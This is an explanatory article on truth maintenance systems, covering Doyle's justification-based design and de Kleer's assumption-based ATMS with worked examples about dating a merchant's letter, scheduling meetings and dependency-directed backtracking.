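# Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems: Tracking Which Conclusions Rest on Which Assumptions

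## Why a program records the reasons for its conclusions

A truth maintenance system (TMS) is the part of a reasoning program that records the reasons for each conclusion. When a reason fails, the TMS uses this record to work out which conclusions have lost their support. Artificial intelligence researchers built the first such systems in the 1970s, for programs that analysed electronic circuits or solved other problems by trial and error. An assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), a design from the 1980s, computes the smallest sets of assumptions that suffice to derive each conclusion.

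Programs need a record of the reasons for their conclusions because they often have to make choices before they have enough information. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, points out that a program searching for a solution repeatedly faces alternatives that look equally good, most of which turn out to be wrong. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, adds that two sources may contradict each other, the world may change after it has been described, and a source may retract a statement.

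### A letter and an envelope

Suppose an archive uses a program to catalogue the papers of a merchant named Hale. One undated letter is in a folder with an empty envelope postmarked Lisbon, March 1911. The program guesses that the two belong together, so it concludes that Hale wrote the letter in March 1911 and was in Lisbon at the time. The letter mentions his new house in Cork, so the program concludes that he had bought it by then. According to his wife's diary, the couple travelled together all that spring, so the program concludes that she was in Lisbon too. The letter begins "Dear brother", and Hale had only one brother, so the program enters Thomas Hale as the recipient.

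Then an archivist types in another line of the letter, in which Hale describes driving across a bridge. According to a county survey, the bridge opened in 1913.

So the guess about the envelope is probably wrong. If the program has stored its conclusions as a bare list, it can delete only the guess, but then the catalogue still dates the letter to March 1911 and still lists Hale as owning the house by that month. Or it can return to its state before the guess, but then it loses everything it has added since, including the recipient's name, which had nothing to do with the envelope. That loss is small with half a dozen entries, but large with thousands of conclusions, some of which took hours to compute.

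Now suppose we add a Lisbon hotel register with Hale's signature, dated March 1911. It places him and his wife in the city, whatever the truth about the envelope. The program should therefore drop its conclusions about the date of the letter and the purchase of the house, and keep those about Lisbon, the wife's journey and the recipient. The statements alone don't show which to drop, because that depends on how the program reached each one.

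The program can drop the purchase of the house without denying it. Hale may well have owned the house by March 1911, but the program no longer has a reason to conclude this.

### The problem solver and the TMS

De Kleer credits the early truth maintenance systems (TMSs) with forcing a "clean division" on reasoning programs. The problem solver contains the knowledge of the subject and draws the inferences, while the TMS stores them and works out which conclusions they currently support.

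For every statement that matters, the TMS keeps a record called a node. A justification is a recorded inference step from some nodes, the antecedents, to another node, the consequent. In de Kleer's version a justification also has an "informant", a note in which the problem solver describes the step, so that a person can later make sense of it. The cataloguing program would hand over these justifications:

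| Consequent | Antecedents |
|---|---|
| Hale wrote the letter in March 1911 | The envelope belongs to the letter; the postmark reads Lisbon, March 1911 |
| Hale was in Lisbon in March 1911 | The envelope belongs to the letter; the postmark reads Lisbon, March 1911 |
| Hale was in Lisbon in March 1911 | The hotel register has his signature for March 1911 |
| Hale owned the house by March 1911 | Hale wrote the letter in March 1911; the letter mentions the house |
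| Hale's wife was in Lisbon in March 1911 | Hale was in Lisbon in March 1911; the diary has the couple together that spring |
| Thomas Hale is the recipient | The letter opens "Dear brother"; Hale had one brother |
| Contradiction | Hale wrote the letter in March 1911; the letter describes the bridge; the bridge opened in 1913 |

Hale's presence in Lisbon appears twice as a consequent because the program has two independent reasons for it. A node can also be the consequent of one justification and an antecedent of another, as the date of the letter is, so the justifications form a network.

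Some nodes have to start the chains. A premise is a node that holds without depending on anything. The wording of the postmark is a natural premise, since anyone can read it off the paper. An assumption, in the everyday sense, is something taken as true that may later be given up, such as the match between letter and envelope. (Doyle and de Kleer, who designed the two best-known systems, each gave the word a narrower technical meaning.) The opening date of the bridge could be either, but surveys contain mistakes, so a careful designer would enter it as an assumption. If the designer enters it as a premise, the program will never list it as a possible source of error, however doubtful the survey is.

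Only the problem solver uses the internal structure of statements. In de Kleer's example, a problem solver is given P(a) and the rule that whatever is P is also Q. To derive Q(a), it has to match the structure of P(a) against that of the rule. The TMS receives three symbols with no inner structure, plus the information that the third follows from the other two. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, calls them proposition symbols, which an outside observer can interpret as statements about spark plugs or anything else. If someone replaced every sentence about Hale with one about spark plugs and kept the links, the TMS would do the same work.

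Because the TMS ignores the content of assertions, it can serve programs on any subject, but it cannot check an inference. Shapiro notes that in such a system no logical principle ties an assertion to its justifications; the reasoning program sends both and the TMS stores them. Suppose the cataloguing program reported that Hale's presence in Lisbon followed from the postmark alone, and left out the envelope. The TMS would then keep the conclusion even if the guess failed and there were no hotel register, and nothing inside the TMS would reveal the mistake. Martins and Shapiro (1988), in *A Model for Belief Revision*, saw this as a gap in most systems of their day, which passively recorded inferences made elsewhere. Their program computes what each new conclusion depends on from the rule of inference that produced it, so the user does not have to supply the dependencies. This works only where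 every step applies a known logical rule.

### Uses of the record

The most obvious use is explanation. If a reader of the catalogue asks why Hale's wife was in Lisbon, the program can follow the links backwards and answer that she was there because he was and the diary has them travelling together, and that he was there because the hotel register has his signature. McAllester describes such an explanation as a tree with the conclusion at the root, branching into antecedents until it reaches premises, and he requires that no statement appear among its own supports. The diary would equally well support an inference from the wife's presence to the husband's, so without this requirement the program could keep both conclusions after the envelope and the register had been rejected as evidence, with each conclusion supported only by the other and the diary.

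The program can follow the same links forwards to find what to withdraw. They lead from the match between letter and envelope to the date and to Lisbon, and from there to the house and the wife. The program withdraws a conclusion only if none of its justifications still holds, so it keeps Lisbon, which has another justification that does.

The record also saves work, because withdrawing a conclusion does not delete its justification. If a local historian later proves that the survey was wrong and the bridge opened in 1909, the program can return to its guess about the envelope and recover the date and the house without any new reasoning. De Kleer uses a small puzzle to show how much work this can save. Three variables can each be 0 or 1, every choice of a value requires a long calculation (the factorial of 100,000 or of 100,001), and the results must satisfy two conditions. A program that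 tries all eight combinations from scratch performs 3 × 8 = 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking makes the choices one after another and, at a dead end, undoes the latest and tries its alternative. It keeps the results for the choices still in force, so it needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 calculations. Only six of these are different, two for each variable. The other eight are repeats, because the program discards a result whenever it undoes an earlier choice, even one that had no bearing on the result.

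De Kleer himself calls the puzzle pathological, and the time saved does depend on the inferences being slow to repeat. If each step is very quick, storing and looking up the justifications can take longer than redoing the reasoning.

These systems were invented, though, to find the source of a contradiction. Shapiro imagines a program that has taken in a hundred assertions and finds that the hundred-and-first reveals a contradiction. Without records, it removes the hundredth and tries again, then the ninety-ninth, until the contradiction disappears. If the third assertion is at fault, the program removes ninety-seven others unnecessarily first. With records, it starts from the contradiction and traces the links back to its sources. In the archive, these are the match between letter and envelope and, if the designer entered it as an assumption, the survey's date for the bridge. The program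 never considers removing the hotel register or the identity of the brother.

The links do not show which of the two suspect assumptions is wrong. Martins and Shapiro's program presents the candidates and lets the user choose.

### Origins

The idea of recording the reasons for a program's conclusions came out of electrical engineering. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Richard Stallman and Gerald Jay Sussman wrote a set of rules called EL that analysed circuits by working outwards from known voltages and currents. Transistors made this difficult because each can be in one of several states, and different laws apply in each state. Stallman recalled in an interview with Techrights (2025) that the program guessed a transistor's state, deduced what followed for the rest of the circuit, and, if it reached a contradiction, went back and guessed a different state. In *Forward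 Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, Stallman and Sussman (1976; journal version 1977) attached to every deduced fact a justification that named the earlier facts and the rule used to deduce it. Users could read these justifications to understand an analysis, and the program used them to track which facts belonged to the hypothesis under study. After a contradiction, the program also used them to return to a guess that had contributed to it, a technique Stallman and Sussman named dependency-directed backtracking. In *Electrical Design*, Sussman (1977) wrote that to find and remove the bugs in a design, an engineer needs an analysis in which every result comes with the exact set of assumptions it depends on.

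Jon Doyle, also at MIT, turned the technique into a component that any program could use. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, defined a truth maintenance system as a way of recording justifications for a program's beliefs and updating those beliefs when new information arrives. The full account followed in 1979. Martins and Shapiro, in *Theoretical Foundations for Belief Revision*, call Doyle's system the first domain-independent system of its kind. McAllester, looking back after twelve years, thought the lasting idea was the independent module, more than any mechanism inside it. He had built his own variant in 1978, in which a statement could be true, false or unknown.

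These early systems stored the immediate reasons for each conclusion, as in the table above. In the early 1980s several researchers began to store the underlying assumptions instead. Martins and Shapiro say that their program, SNeBR, was the first such system implemented, and they believe it strongly influenced de Kleer's work. De Kleer, whose 1986 paper became the standard reference, acknowledges that his system is similar to Martins's, but says he designed it because he was frustrated with the existing packages. They could not hold several contradictory assumptions at once, which his programs for analysing and troubleshooting circuits constantly needed to do. The two accounts are compatible, and the need was common enough that more than one group could have found the same solution.

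The name "truth maintenance" has stuck, although it is misleading. A TMS cannot tell whether what it has stored about Hale or his letter is true. If the hotel register is a forgery, every conclusion that rests on it remains justified in the system, though it may be false. Doyle came to regard "truth maintenance" as a misnomer and proposed "reason maintenance systems" as a less deceptive name (Doyle, 1983). Others prefer "belief revision" because no program can guarantee that what it has stored is true. Shapiro treats belief revision and truth maintenance as essentially the same thing.

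Today many programs that draw conclusions and act on them are language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and may keep a memory between sessions. Such an agent may cancel an order or delete a file because of something it read a week earlier. Whoever is responsible for the result will want to know what the agent read and what else it concluded from it. A TMS could answer such questions about Hale's letter because the problem solver had reported every step, but a language model is not required to do so. Can this kind of record still show what an agent's conclusions and actions rest on?

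## Doyle's truth maintenance system: belief by current justification

Jon Doyle's system keeps one set of current beliefs for the whole program and revises it whenever the problem solver reports a new justification. A node is *in* if at least one of its justifications currently supports it, and *out* otherwise. In the Hale catalogue, every conclusion followed from other things the program believed. Doyle also let a program believe something because it did *not* believe something else, and many of his system's strengths and difficulties come from that.

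### Support-list justifications

Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, describes the main form of justification, the support-list justification. It has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out.

If both lists are empty, nothing can make the justification invalid, so its consequent is always in. Doyle represents premises this way. If only the out-list is empty, the justification records an ordinary deduction, like all those in the Hale table. Anything on the out-list acts as an "unless" condition. For example, the cataloguing program could justify its guess that the envelope belongs to the letter by leaving the in-list empty and putting "the envelope does not belong to the letter" on the out-list. The guess would then stay in as long as the program had no reason to reject it.

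Doyle calls such justifications non-monotonic because a new belief can invalidate an old conclusion. In ordinary mathematical logic, a proof stays valid however many axioms we add.

Doyle defines an assumption as a node whose current support has a non-empty out-list. The in-list gives the reasons for making the assumption, and the out-list gives the "specific incompleteness of knowledge" that permits it. Whether a node is an assumption therefore depends on its current support, not its content, so a node can stop being an assumption while still being believed.

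A node that is out need not be false. The TMS cannot recognise that one statement denies another, so each needs its own node. Two nodes with two states each allow four combinations:

| Hale owned the house by March 1911 | Hale did not own the house by March 1911 | What the program has |
|---|---|---|
| in | out | A reason to think he owned it |
| out | in | A reason to think he did not, such as a deed of sale from 1912 |
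| out | out | No reason either way, as after the guess about the envelope failed |
| in | in | Reasons for both |

A single node marked true or false could not represent the last two rows. The TMS does not prevent the last row on its own. To rule it out, the problem solver has to add a justification with both nodes on the in-list and a node marked as a contradiction as the consequent. The TMS only makes sure that beliefs fit the recorded justifications. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, rejects the common impression that it keeps them logically consistent.

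### A meeting on Wednesday

Doyle's paper of 1979 illustrates all this with an office program that is trying to schedule a meeting. The program begins with three nodes:

| Node | Statement | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | The meeting is on Wednesday | (empty) | N-2 |
| N-2 | The meeting is not on Wednesday | no justification yet | |
| N-3 | The meeting is at one o'clock | N-1 and a rule about Wednesdays | (empty) |

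Because of regular commitments, any meeting on a Wednesday has to be at one o'clock. This rule has its own node, which is in.

N-2 has no justification, so it is out. That makes the justification for N-1 valid, so N-1 is in, and it is an assumption in Doyle's sense. N-1 and the rule together justify N-3, so it is also in. N-3 depends on an assumption but is not one itself, because its out-list is empty.

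The program then finds that another engagement already occupies that hour. A second rule gives N-2 a justification whose in-list contains the rule and the two nodes for the day and time of the other engagement. The TMS follows the links forwards from N-2 to N-1 and from N-1 to N-3, and re-examines all three nodes. N-2 now has a valid justification and comes in. N-1 depended on N-2 being out, so N-1 goes out. N-3 depended on N-1 being in, so it goes out too.

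The program now has no belief about the time of the meeting. The system still holds the justifications for N-1 and N-3, though. If someone cancels the other engagement, N-2 loses its support, and the program believes N-1 and N-3 again without reapplying the rule about Wednesdays.

Suppose the director had confirmed Wednesday in writing before the clash. N-1 would then have a second justification, with the director's message on its in-list. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, turned Doyle's informal description into explicit algorithms. When a node is already in, these algorithms store a new justification for it and change nothing else. N-1 would therefore remain an assumption until the clash, then stay in as an ordinary deduction from the message. N-2 would also be in, and the program would have reasons both for and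 against Wednesday.

### Why support must not be circular

A node needs more than a valid justification to be a reasonable belief. In Doyle's example, a program has the fact that X + Y = 4. It derives Y = 3 from X = 1, and the TMS stores the justification. Later the original evidence for X = 1 fails, but the program gets Y = 3 from another source and derives X = 1 from it. Each statement now has a justification with the other on its in-list.

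Then the other source for Y = 3 fails too. If the TMS checked each justification separately, it would leave both X = 1 and Y = 3 in, because each one's justification is valid while the other is in, although the program no longer has any evidence for either. Having both out would also pass the check, because neither justification would then be valid, so the check alone can't distinguish between the two assignments.

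Doyle therefore requires well-founded support, meaning that every node that is in must have a non-circular argument behind it. In Beck's formulation, it must be possible to arrange all the nodes that are in as a sequence n₁, n₂, n₃, … so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. X = 1 would have to come both before and after Y = 3, so no such sequence exists and both have to go out. An assignment of in and out is *admissible* if it meets this condition and every node that has a valid justification is in.

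In Beck's version of the procedure, when a change might affect a node, the TMS marks that node and everything whose current state depends on it "unknown". It then settles what it can. A node with a valid justification comes in, a node whose justifications have all failed goes out, and each settled node may help to settle others. If some nodes are still unknown, the TMS starts to make choices, treating unknown nodes as out. In the arithmetic example, neither node can be settled at first. The TMS then takes X = 1, finds that its justification needs Y = 3, which is still unknown, and puts X = 1 out. Y = 3 then goes out too, which removes the circle.

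To find the affected nodes, the TMS must record why each node is in or out. For a node that is in, it stores one supporting justification, even if several are valid. For a node that is out, it stores, for each justification, one node that makes it fail, either an in-list node that is out or an out-list node that is in.

### Loops through the out-list

Circles that pass through an out-list behave differently. Suppose a program assumes that a talk is on Tuesday unless it believes the talk is on Thursday, and assumes that it is on Thursday unless it believes it is on Tuesday. Two assignments are admissible, one for each day, and the TMS settles on one of them. The choice may depend only on the order in which it examines the nodes.

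A circle with an odd number of out-list links may have no admissible assignment. Beck's smallest case is a single node x whose only justification has an empty in-list and x itself on the out-list. If x is out, the justification is valid, so x must be in, but then the justification is invalid and x must be out.

Nobody would write that justification on purpose, but a small change to the meeting example has the same effect. The meeting clashes with the other engagement only if it is at one o'clock, so a programmer might well add N-3 to the in-list of the justification for N-2. The three nodes would then form a loop with one out-list link, from N-2 to N-1. If N-2 is out, N-1 and then N-3 come in, so N-2 must come in too. If N-2 is in, N-1 and then N-3 go out, so N-2 loses its support. The program can't label the nodes consistently unless a justification from outside the loop settles one of them.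 Doyle's original example avoids this problem because the justification for N-2 cites only the other engagement and the rule.

Doyle's procedure does not reliably detect such loops. Beck shows that for the single node x, it ends by labeling x in, using a justification that requires x to be out. For two nodes, where a holds unless b does and b follows from a, the procedure never finishes, because it keeps resetting both nodes to unknown and starting again.

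A better procedure could catch these small cases, but the general problem is hard. In 1983 Doyle showed that a program can check a proposed assignment in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but he did not know whether a program could construct an assignment as efficiently. Charles Elkan's 1990 answer, cited by Beck, was that deciding whether a network has any admissible assignment is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem remains hard even if the program already has an admissible assignment and adds just one justification.

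### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

A program often discovers that its assumptions conflict only by working out what follows from them. In the altered meeting example, the problem solver should not use N-3 to justify N-2 directly. It should report a contradiction that follows from N-3 and the other engagement, and leave the repair to the TMS. Doyle's system then applies dependency-directed backtracking, the technique that Stallman and Sussman had developed for circuits:

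1. A node marked as a contradiction comes in.
2. The TMS traces its current support backwards and collects the assumptions it finds there, A₁ to Aₙ.
3. It creates a new node, called a nogood, for the statement that A₁ to Aₙ cannot all hold together.
4. It chooses one of these assumptions as the culprit. The culprit is in only because certain nodes on its out-list, D₁ to Dₖ, are out.
5. It chooses one of these, say D₁, and gives it a justification. The in-list contains the nogood and all the assumptions except the culprit. The out-list contains D₂ to Dₖ.
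6. D₁ comes in, so the culprit goes out. If the contradiction still has support from elsewhere, the TMS starts again.

Doyle compares the last steps to a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which one rejects a hypothesis because it leads to a contradiction.

The nogood has to remain in after the contradiction has gone, or the culprit would come straight back, creating another odd loop. Doyle therefore gives the nogood what he calls a conditional-proof justification, which is valid if the contradiction would be in whenever the assumptions were in, even if they are not in now. In the altered meeting example, the only assumption is N-1, so the nogood means that Wednesday is impossible. It depends on the two rules and the other engagement but not on N-1. The nogood brings N-2 in and sends N-1, N-3 and the contradiction out, after which nothing changes. Testing such a justification exactly would mean examining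 states other than the current one, and Doyle writes that his program uses an approximation instead.

Suppose a program planning a lecture assumes that the lecture is on Thursday, unless it believes otherwise, and that the lecture is in the hall, unless it believes the lecture is in the annexe. The program is then told that painters will close the hall on Thursday, and it reports a contradiction that follows from Thursday, the hall and the painters. The TMS finds the two assumptions behind the contradiction and records a nogood, which states that they cannot hold together. If it picks the hall as the culprit, it gives "the lecture is in the annexe" a justification with the nogood and Thursday on its in-list. The annexe comes in, the hall goes out, and the contradiction disappears.

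Next the speaker writes that she cannot come on Thursday, so Thursday goes out. The annexe was in only because of the nogood and Thursday, so it goes out too, and the hall comes back in. The hall would also come back in if the painters postponed their work, because the nogood would then lose its support.

Doyle (1979) calls this the reasoned retraction of assumptions. To retract an assumption, the program must have a reason against it, which the TMS stores like any other justification. If that reason later fails, the TMS restores the assumption.

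The same mechanism corrects a bad choice of culprit. Suppose the speaker can come on Thursday but the annexe turns out to have no projector, which produces a second contradiction. The TMS traces this contradiction from the annexe back to the nogood and Thursday. Thursday is now the only assumption involved, so the TMS retracts it. The annexe then loses its support, the TMS restores the hall, and the program concludes that the lecture must be in the hall on some other day.

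Doyle's program picks the first culprit automatically and largely arbitrarily, whereas Martins and Shapiro's asks the user. Automatic choice is convenient in a search with thousands of dead ends, but for a lecture someone might prefer to be asked.

What replaces a rejected assumption depends on how the programmer filled in the out-list. If the out-list contains the alternatives, as with the annexe, rejecting one assumption brings in another, and Doyle lets the backtracker pick the replacement at random. If it contains only the denial of the assumption, as with Thursday, nothing replaces the assumption until the problem solver makes another proposal. The programmer can also have the alternatives tried in a fixed order, such as Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. Each day gets a justification with the denial of the previous day on the in-list and the day's own denial on the out-list, so Tuesday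 comes in when the program rejects Monday.

In this kind of backtracking, Doyle's program takes ordinary deductions to be correct and looks for errors only among the assumptions beneath the contradiction. If the notice about the painters was a mistake and the program entered it as a premise, the TMS will move the lecture anyway. If it finds no assumptions, it stops and leaves the contradiction in.

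Beck raises a more technical objection. The backtracker adds justifications that the problem solver never supplied, so the resulting beliefs may be admissible for the enlarged set of justifications but not for the original one. This happens in the lecture example, where no rule placed the lecture in the annexe. The conclusion that it is there is sensible if the hall and the annexe are the only rooms, which the programmer has to ensure.

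Reasoned retraction is also inconvenient for programs that need to delete facts freely. In *Building Problem Solvers*, Forbus and de Kleer (1993) call it "a very rigid form of rationality", because a program can remove a well-justified fact only by defeating its justification. Old justifications also stay in memory in case they become valid again, so the database fills up with records that may never be needed.

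### Which steps the records save

De Kleer's three-variable puzzle shows how this recording can save work in a search. The variables are x, y and z, and the factorials calculated from them are a, b and c. The puzzle requires that a differ from b and that b differ from c.

Brute force needed 24 calculations, and ordinary backtracking, also called chronological, needed 14. These are its fourteen steps, with one calculation in each:

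| Step | Values chosen | Outcome | What the program wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 | | |
| 2 | x = 0, y = 0 | | |
| 3 | x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 | fails | |
| 4 | x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 | fails | x and y already clashed at step 3 |
| 5 | x = 0, y = 1 | | |
| 6 | x = 0, y = 1, z = 0 | solution | repeats the calculation for z = 0 |
| 7 | x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 | fails | repeats the calculation for z = 1 |
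| 8 | x = 1 | | |
| 9 | x = 1, y = 0 | | repeats the calculation for y = 0 |
| 10 | x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 | fails | y and z already clashed at step 3; repeats z = 0 |
| 11 | x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 | solution | repeats the calculation for z = 1 |
| 12 | x = 1, y = 1 | | repeats the calculation for y = 1 |
| 13 | x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 | fails | repeats the calculation for z = 0 |
| 14 | x = 1, y = 1, z = 1 | fails | x and y clashed at step 13, y and z at step 7; repeats z = 1 |

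De Kleer separates the waste into several kinds, and dependency records deal with three of them. Steps 4 and 14 are futile backtracking. At step 3 the equal values of x and y already break the first condition, so changing z cannot help. The program finds this by tracing the contradiction to its sources, and it goes back to y at once.

Steps 10 and 14 rediscover known contradictions. Step 3 breaks the second condition too, because y and z are both 0. If the program checks both conditions there, it can record a nogood for each clash. It then compares every new combination with its nogoods and rejects step 10 without trying it. A program that stops at the first failed condition records only one clash and has to find the other later.

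The eight repeated calculations are in steps 6, 7 and 9 to 14. A TMS avoids them all because it only marks a result as out and keeps its justification. When z = 0 is believed again, the TMS restores the value of c without recalculating it.

The records do not fix a bad order of tests. At step 3 the program chooses a value for z before comparing a with b, although it could have compared them after step 2. It makes the same mistake at step 13, but wastes less work there because the value of c is already available. If the program compared a with b before choosing z, even chronological backtracking would skip steps 3, 4, 13 and 14.

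Even a careful programmer may need dependency records because, as de Kleer points out, good ordering does not always prevent futile backtracking. An example from Forbus and de Kleer shows this. A designer has to choose A or B, then C or D, then E or F. A is incompatible with C, and B with E, and choosing D together with F requires a long engineering calculation. In that order, chronological backtracking performs the long calculation twice, once with A and once with B. If the designer leaves the choice between A and B until last, the program performs the calculation only once, but it discovers the clash between A and C twice, once with E and once with F, and no fixed order avoids both repetitions.

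The program still finds exactly the solutions it would have found by trying everything, but with less work and without using any knowledge of the subject. De Kleer remarks in a footnote that someone who analysed the equations could solve the puzzle without calculating anything. Different numbers here have different factorials, so it is enough that x differs from y and y from z.

The nogoods take up space, and in a hard search their number can grow exponentially with the number of choices. Returning to an early choice can also undo good decisions made after it. Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* addresses both problems with a variant that moves the point of return deeper into the search. The variant needs only polynomial space and still finds a solution if one exists.

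Doyle's system also holds only one state at a time. The puzzle has two solutions, at steps 6 and 11, and the program has to mark the first one *out* before it can reach the second.

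## De Kleer's assumption-based system: labels, environments and nogoods

An ATMS can hold both solutions of the puzzle at once because it stores each result with the assumptions it depends on. These assumptions must stay the same throughout a run, unlike Doyle's, which change with a node's current support. De Kleer therefore separates the decision to assume something from the thing assumed, and uses "assumption" only for the decision.

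In the Hale catalogue, let M be the decision to treat the envelope as belonging to the letter, and let m be the statement that it does belong. The problem solver connects them with the justification M ⇒ m, where M is the only antecedent and m is the consequent. Capital letters stand for assumptions, as in de Kleer's paper.

The distinction matters when the program gives up a guess. Suppose a conservator finds that the creases in the letter fit the envelope exactly, so m gets a second justification. The archive then decides that its program should no longer guess about envelopes. Because M and m are separate nodes, the problem solver reports that M is unacceptable, and m keeps its support from the creases. If they were one node, the program would have to reject the statement to reject the guess, even though there is now good evidence for the statement.

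One assumption can also support many statements. If the archive decides to trust the wife's diary, that assumption can support every entry. A designer can also make an inference step retractable by adding an assumption to its antecedents. The step from Hale's presence in Lisbon to his wife's could include the assumption that the couple did not separate for a few days. Giving up that assumption would disable this step without affecting the statements about the diary or Hale's own whereabouts.

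De Kleer reports "considerable controversy" over whether an assumption may have a justification. He sees little sense in justifying one, because every chain of support is meant to end in assumptions, but his program allows it.

### Environments, nogoods and contexts

An environment is a set of assumptions. Let J be all the justifications that the problem solver has reported so far. A node n *holds* in an environment E if n follows from E and J together:

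E ∪ J ⊢ n

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side is derivable from the left. A special node, ⊥, stands for contradiction. An environment is a nogood if ⊥ follows from it:

E ∪ J ⊢ ⊥

Any other environment is consistent. The context of a consistent environment contains its assumptions and every node that holds in it.

Suppose the Hale catalogue has three assumptions: M, as before; S, the decision to trust the survey's date for the bridge; and R, the decision to treat the hotel register as genuine. The example no longer uses the creases. The designer enters as premises everything else the archivist can read off the papers. Three assumptions give eight environments, from the empty set to {M, S, R}. The letter cannot date from 1911 and describe a bridge that opened in 1913, so {M, S} is a nogood, and so is {M, S, R}. The other six environments are consistent.

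Two of the six are worth comparing. In the context of {M, R}, Hale wrote the letter in March 1911 and owned the house by then. In the context of {S, R}, the bridge opened in 1913 and the program has no date for the letter. Hale and his wife are in Lisbon in both. The archivist can view these contexts side by side because the ATMS does not have to choose between them.

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, so a program with more than a few dozen assumptions cannot list them all. De Kleer observes that it seldom needs to, because problem solvers rarely use the full contents of a context. They usually need to check only whether a particular node holds in it, or whether it has become inconsistent. He therefore designed the ATMS to give each node a label, a short description of the contexts in which the node holds, instead of keeping a list of nodes for each context.

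### What a label must contain

The simplest label would list every consistent environment in which the node holds. Forbus and de Kleer give an example in which a node h holds in six environments:

{A, D}, {B, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, D, E}, {B, D, E}, {A, B, D, E}

The label needs only two of these, {A, D} and {B, D}, because a program can recover the other four as their supersets. If h follows from A and D, it also follows from A, D and anything else, since an ATMS justification has no out-list through which an extra belief could defeat it.

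De Kleer makes this exact with four conditions. Here L(n) is the label of node n.

| Property | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | For every E in L(n): E ∪ J ⊬ ⊥ | No environment in the label leads to a contradiction |
| Sound | For every E in L(n): E ∪ J ⊢ n | The node follows from every environment in the label |
| Complete | For every consistent E with E ∪ J ⊢ n, there is an E′ in L(n) with E′ ⊆ E | The label covers every consistent environment in which the node holds |
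| Minimal | There are no E and E′ in L(n) with E′ ⊂ E | No environment in the label contains another |

The correct label for Hale's presence in Lisbon is {{M}, {R}}, since either the envelope or the register is enough. Each condition rules out a different fault:

- **Consistency.** Suppose the program derived from M and S that Hale described the bridge two years before it opened. Without the consistency condition, {M, S} would stay in the label of that conclusion, and the problem solver could go on working out the consequences of two assumptions that cannot both be right.
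- **Soundness.** If {S} got into the Lisbon label, the program would place Hale in Lisbon because it trusted a survey of bridges in another country.
- **Completeness.** If {R} were missing, the program would lose Hale's stay in Lisbon in the context of {S, R}, although the register still supports it.
- **Minimality.** If the label also contained {M, R}, the program would still give correct yes-or-no answers, but it would do needless work, and a reader might think that one line of support needed both the envelope and the register.

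With a correct label, the program can determine whether a node holds in a consistent environment E by checking whether E contains one of the label's environments. In {S, R}, for example, the Lisbon node holds because its label includes {R}, but the purchase of the house, whose label is {{M}}, does not.

Minimality also ensures that the environments in a correct label contain no unnecessary assumptions. If the node still followed after an assumption was removed from an environment, completeness would require a smaller environment in the label, and minimality would then exclude the larger one. In Wotawa's lecture slides, *ATMS*, a label is minimal only if the node follows from no proper subset of any of its environments. De Kleer's condition compares only the environments already in the label, so it gives the same result only when the label is also complete.

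All four conditions are relative to J, so a label can be no better than the justifications the problem solver has reported. The ATMS also cannot detect when two nodes mean the same thing. If the catalogue had one node for "Hale was in Lisbon", supported by the envelope, and another for "Hale stayed in Lisbon", supported by the register, each label would lack half the evidence. De Kleer makes the problem solver responsible for giving every form of the same statement the same node, and warns that many of the system's advantages disappear otherwise.

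### Four kinds of node

An ATMS treats all its nodes alike, but their justifications and labels fall into four patterns:

| Kind of node | Justification | Label | In the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | One with no antecedents | {{}} | The wording of the postmark |
| Assumption | Itself | {{M}} | The decision M |
| Assumed node | One that cites an assumption | {{M}}, plus any other support | The envelope belongs to the letter |
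| Derived node | Only ones that cite other kinds of node | Whatever the ATMS computes | Hale was in Lisbon: {{M}, {R}} |

The number of environments in a node's label need not match the number of its justifications. In one of de Kleer's examples, the node w = 1 has two justifications, one from b and one from c and d together, but its label has three environments: {A, B}, {C} and {E}. One justification can contribute several environments because it passes on every combination of assumptions that supports its antecedents.

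Unlike the empty label {}, the label {{}} contains one environment, the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every environment, so a node with this label holds no matter what the program assumes. Premises have this label, and so does anything that follows from premises alone, such as the conclusion that Thomas Hale is the recipient.

An empty label contains no environments, so its node holds in no consistent environment found so far. Either no chain of justifications reaches the node, or every chain that does requires assumptions that contradict one another. The node's statement is not necessarily false. Every new node except an assumption starts with an empty label, and a later justification may give it support, so the ATMS must keep such nodes and their justifications.

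De Kleer sorts nodes by whether their status can still change. A node that holds in the empty environment stays true for the rest of the run, and a node that the problem solver has permanently ruled out stays false. Any other node can gain its first consistent environment or lose its last one at any time. De Kleer calls such a node "in" when at least one consistent set of assumptions supports it and "out" when none does. In Doyle's system, by contrast, "in" means that the program currently believes the node.

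An omitted antecedent can also produce the label {{}}. If the problem solver leaves the envelope out of its reasons for placing Hale in Lisbon, that conclusion appears to depend on no assumptions.

### Updating the labels

Labels change when the problem solver adds a justification. Suppose it reports that n follows from x₁, …, xₖ. The simple version of de Kleer's algorithm then works as follows:

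1. Take one environment from the label of each antecedent and form their union. Do this for every possible combination. If n has other justifications, do the same for them and put all the results together.
2. Drop every environment that is a superset of another.
3. Drop every environment that contains a known nogood.
4. Compare the result with the old label of n. If they are the same, stop.
5. If n is the contradiction node ⊥, add each of the resulting environments to the database of nogoods. Delete from that database any nogood that contains a smaller one. Then remove from every label in the system each environment that contains a nogood.
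6. If n is any other node, store the new label and repeat the procedure for each node that has n as an antecedent.

Step 1 takes unions because a conclusion needs everything its antecedents need. If any antecedent has an empty label, there is no environment to choose from it, so the justification contributes none. A premise has no antecedents, and the union of no sets is the empty set, so its label is {{}}.

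Steps 2 and 3 can come in either order. If the smaller of two environments contains a nogood, the larger one contains it too, so dropping the larger one first never loses a usable environment.

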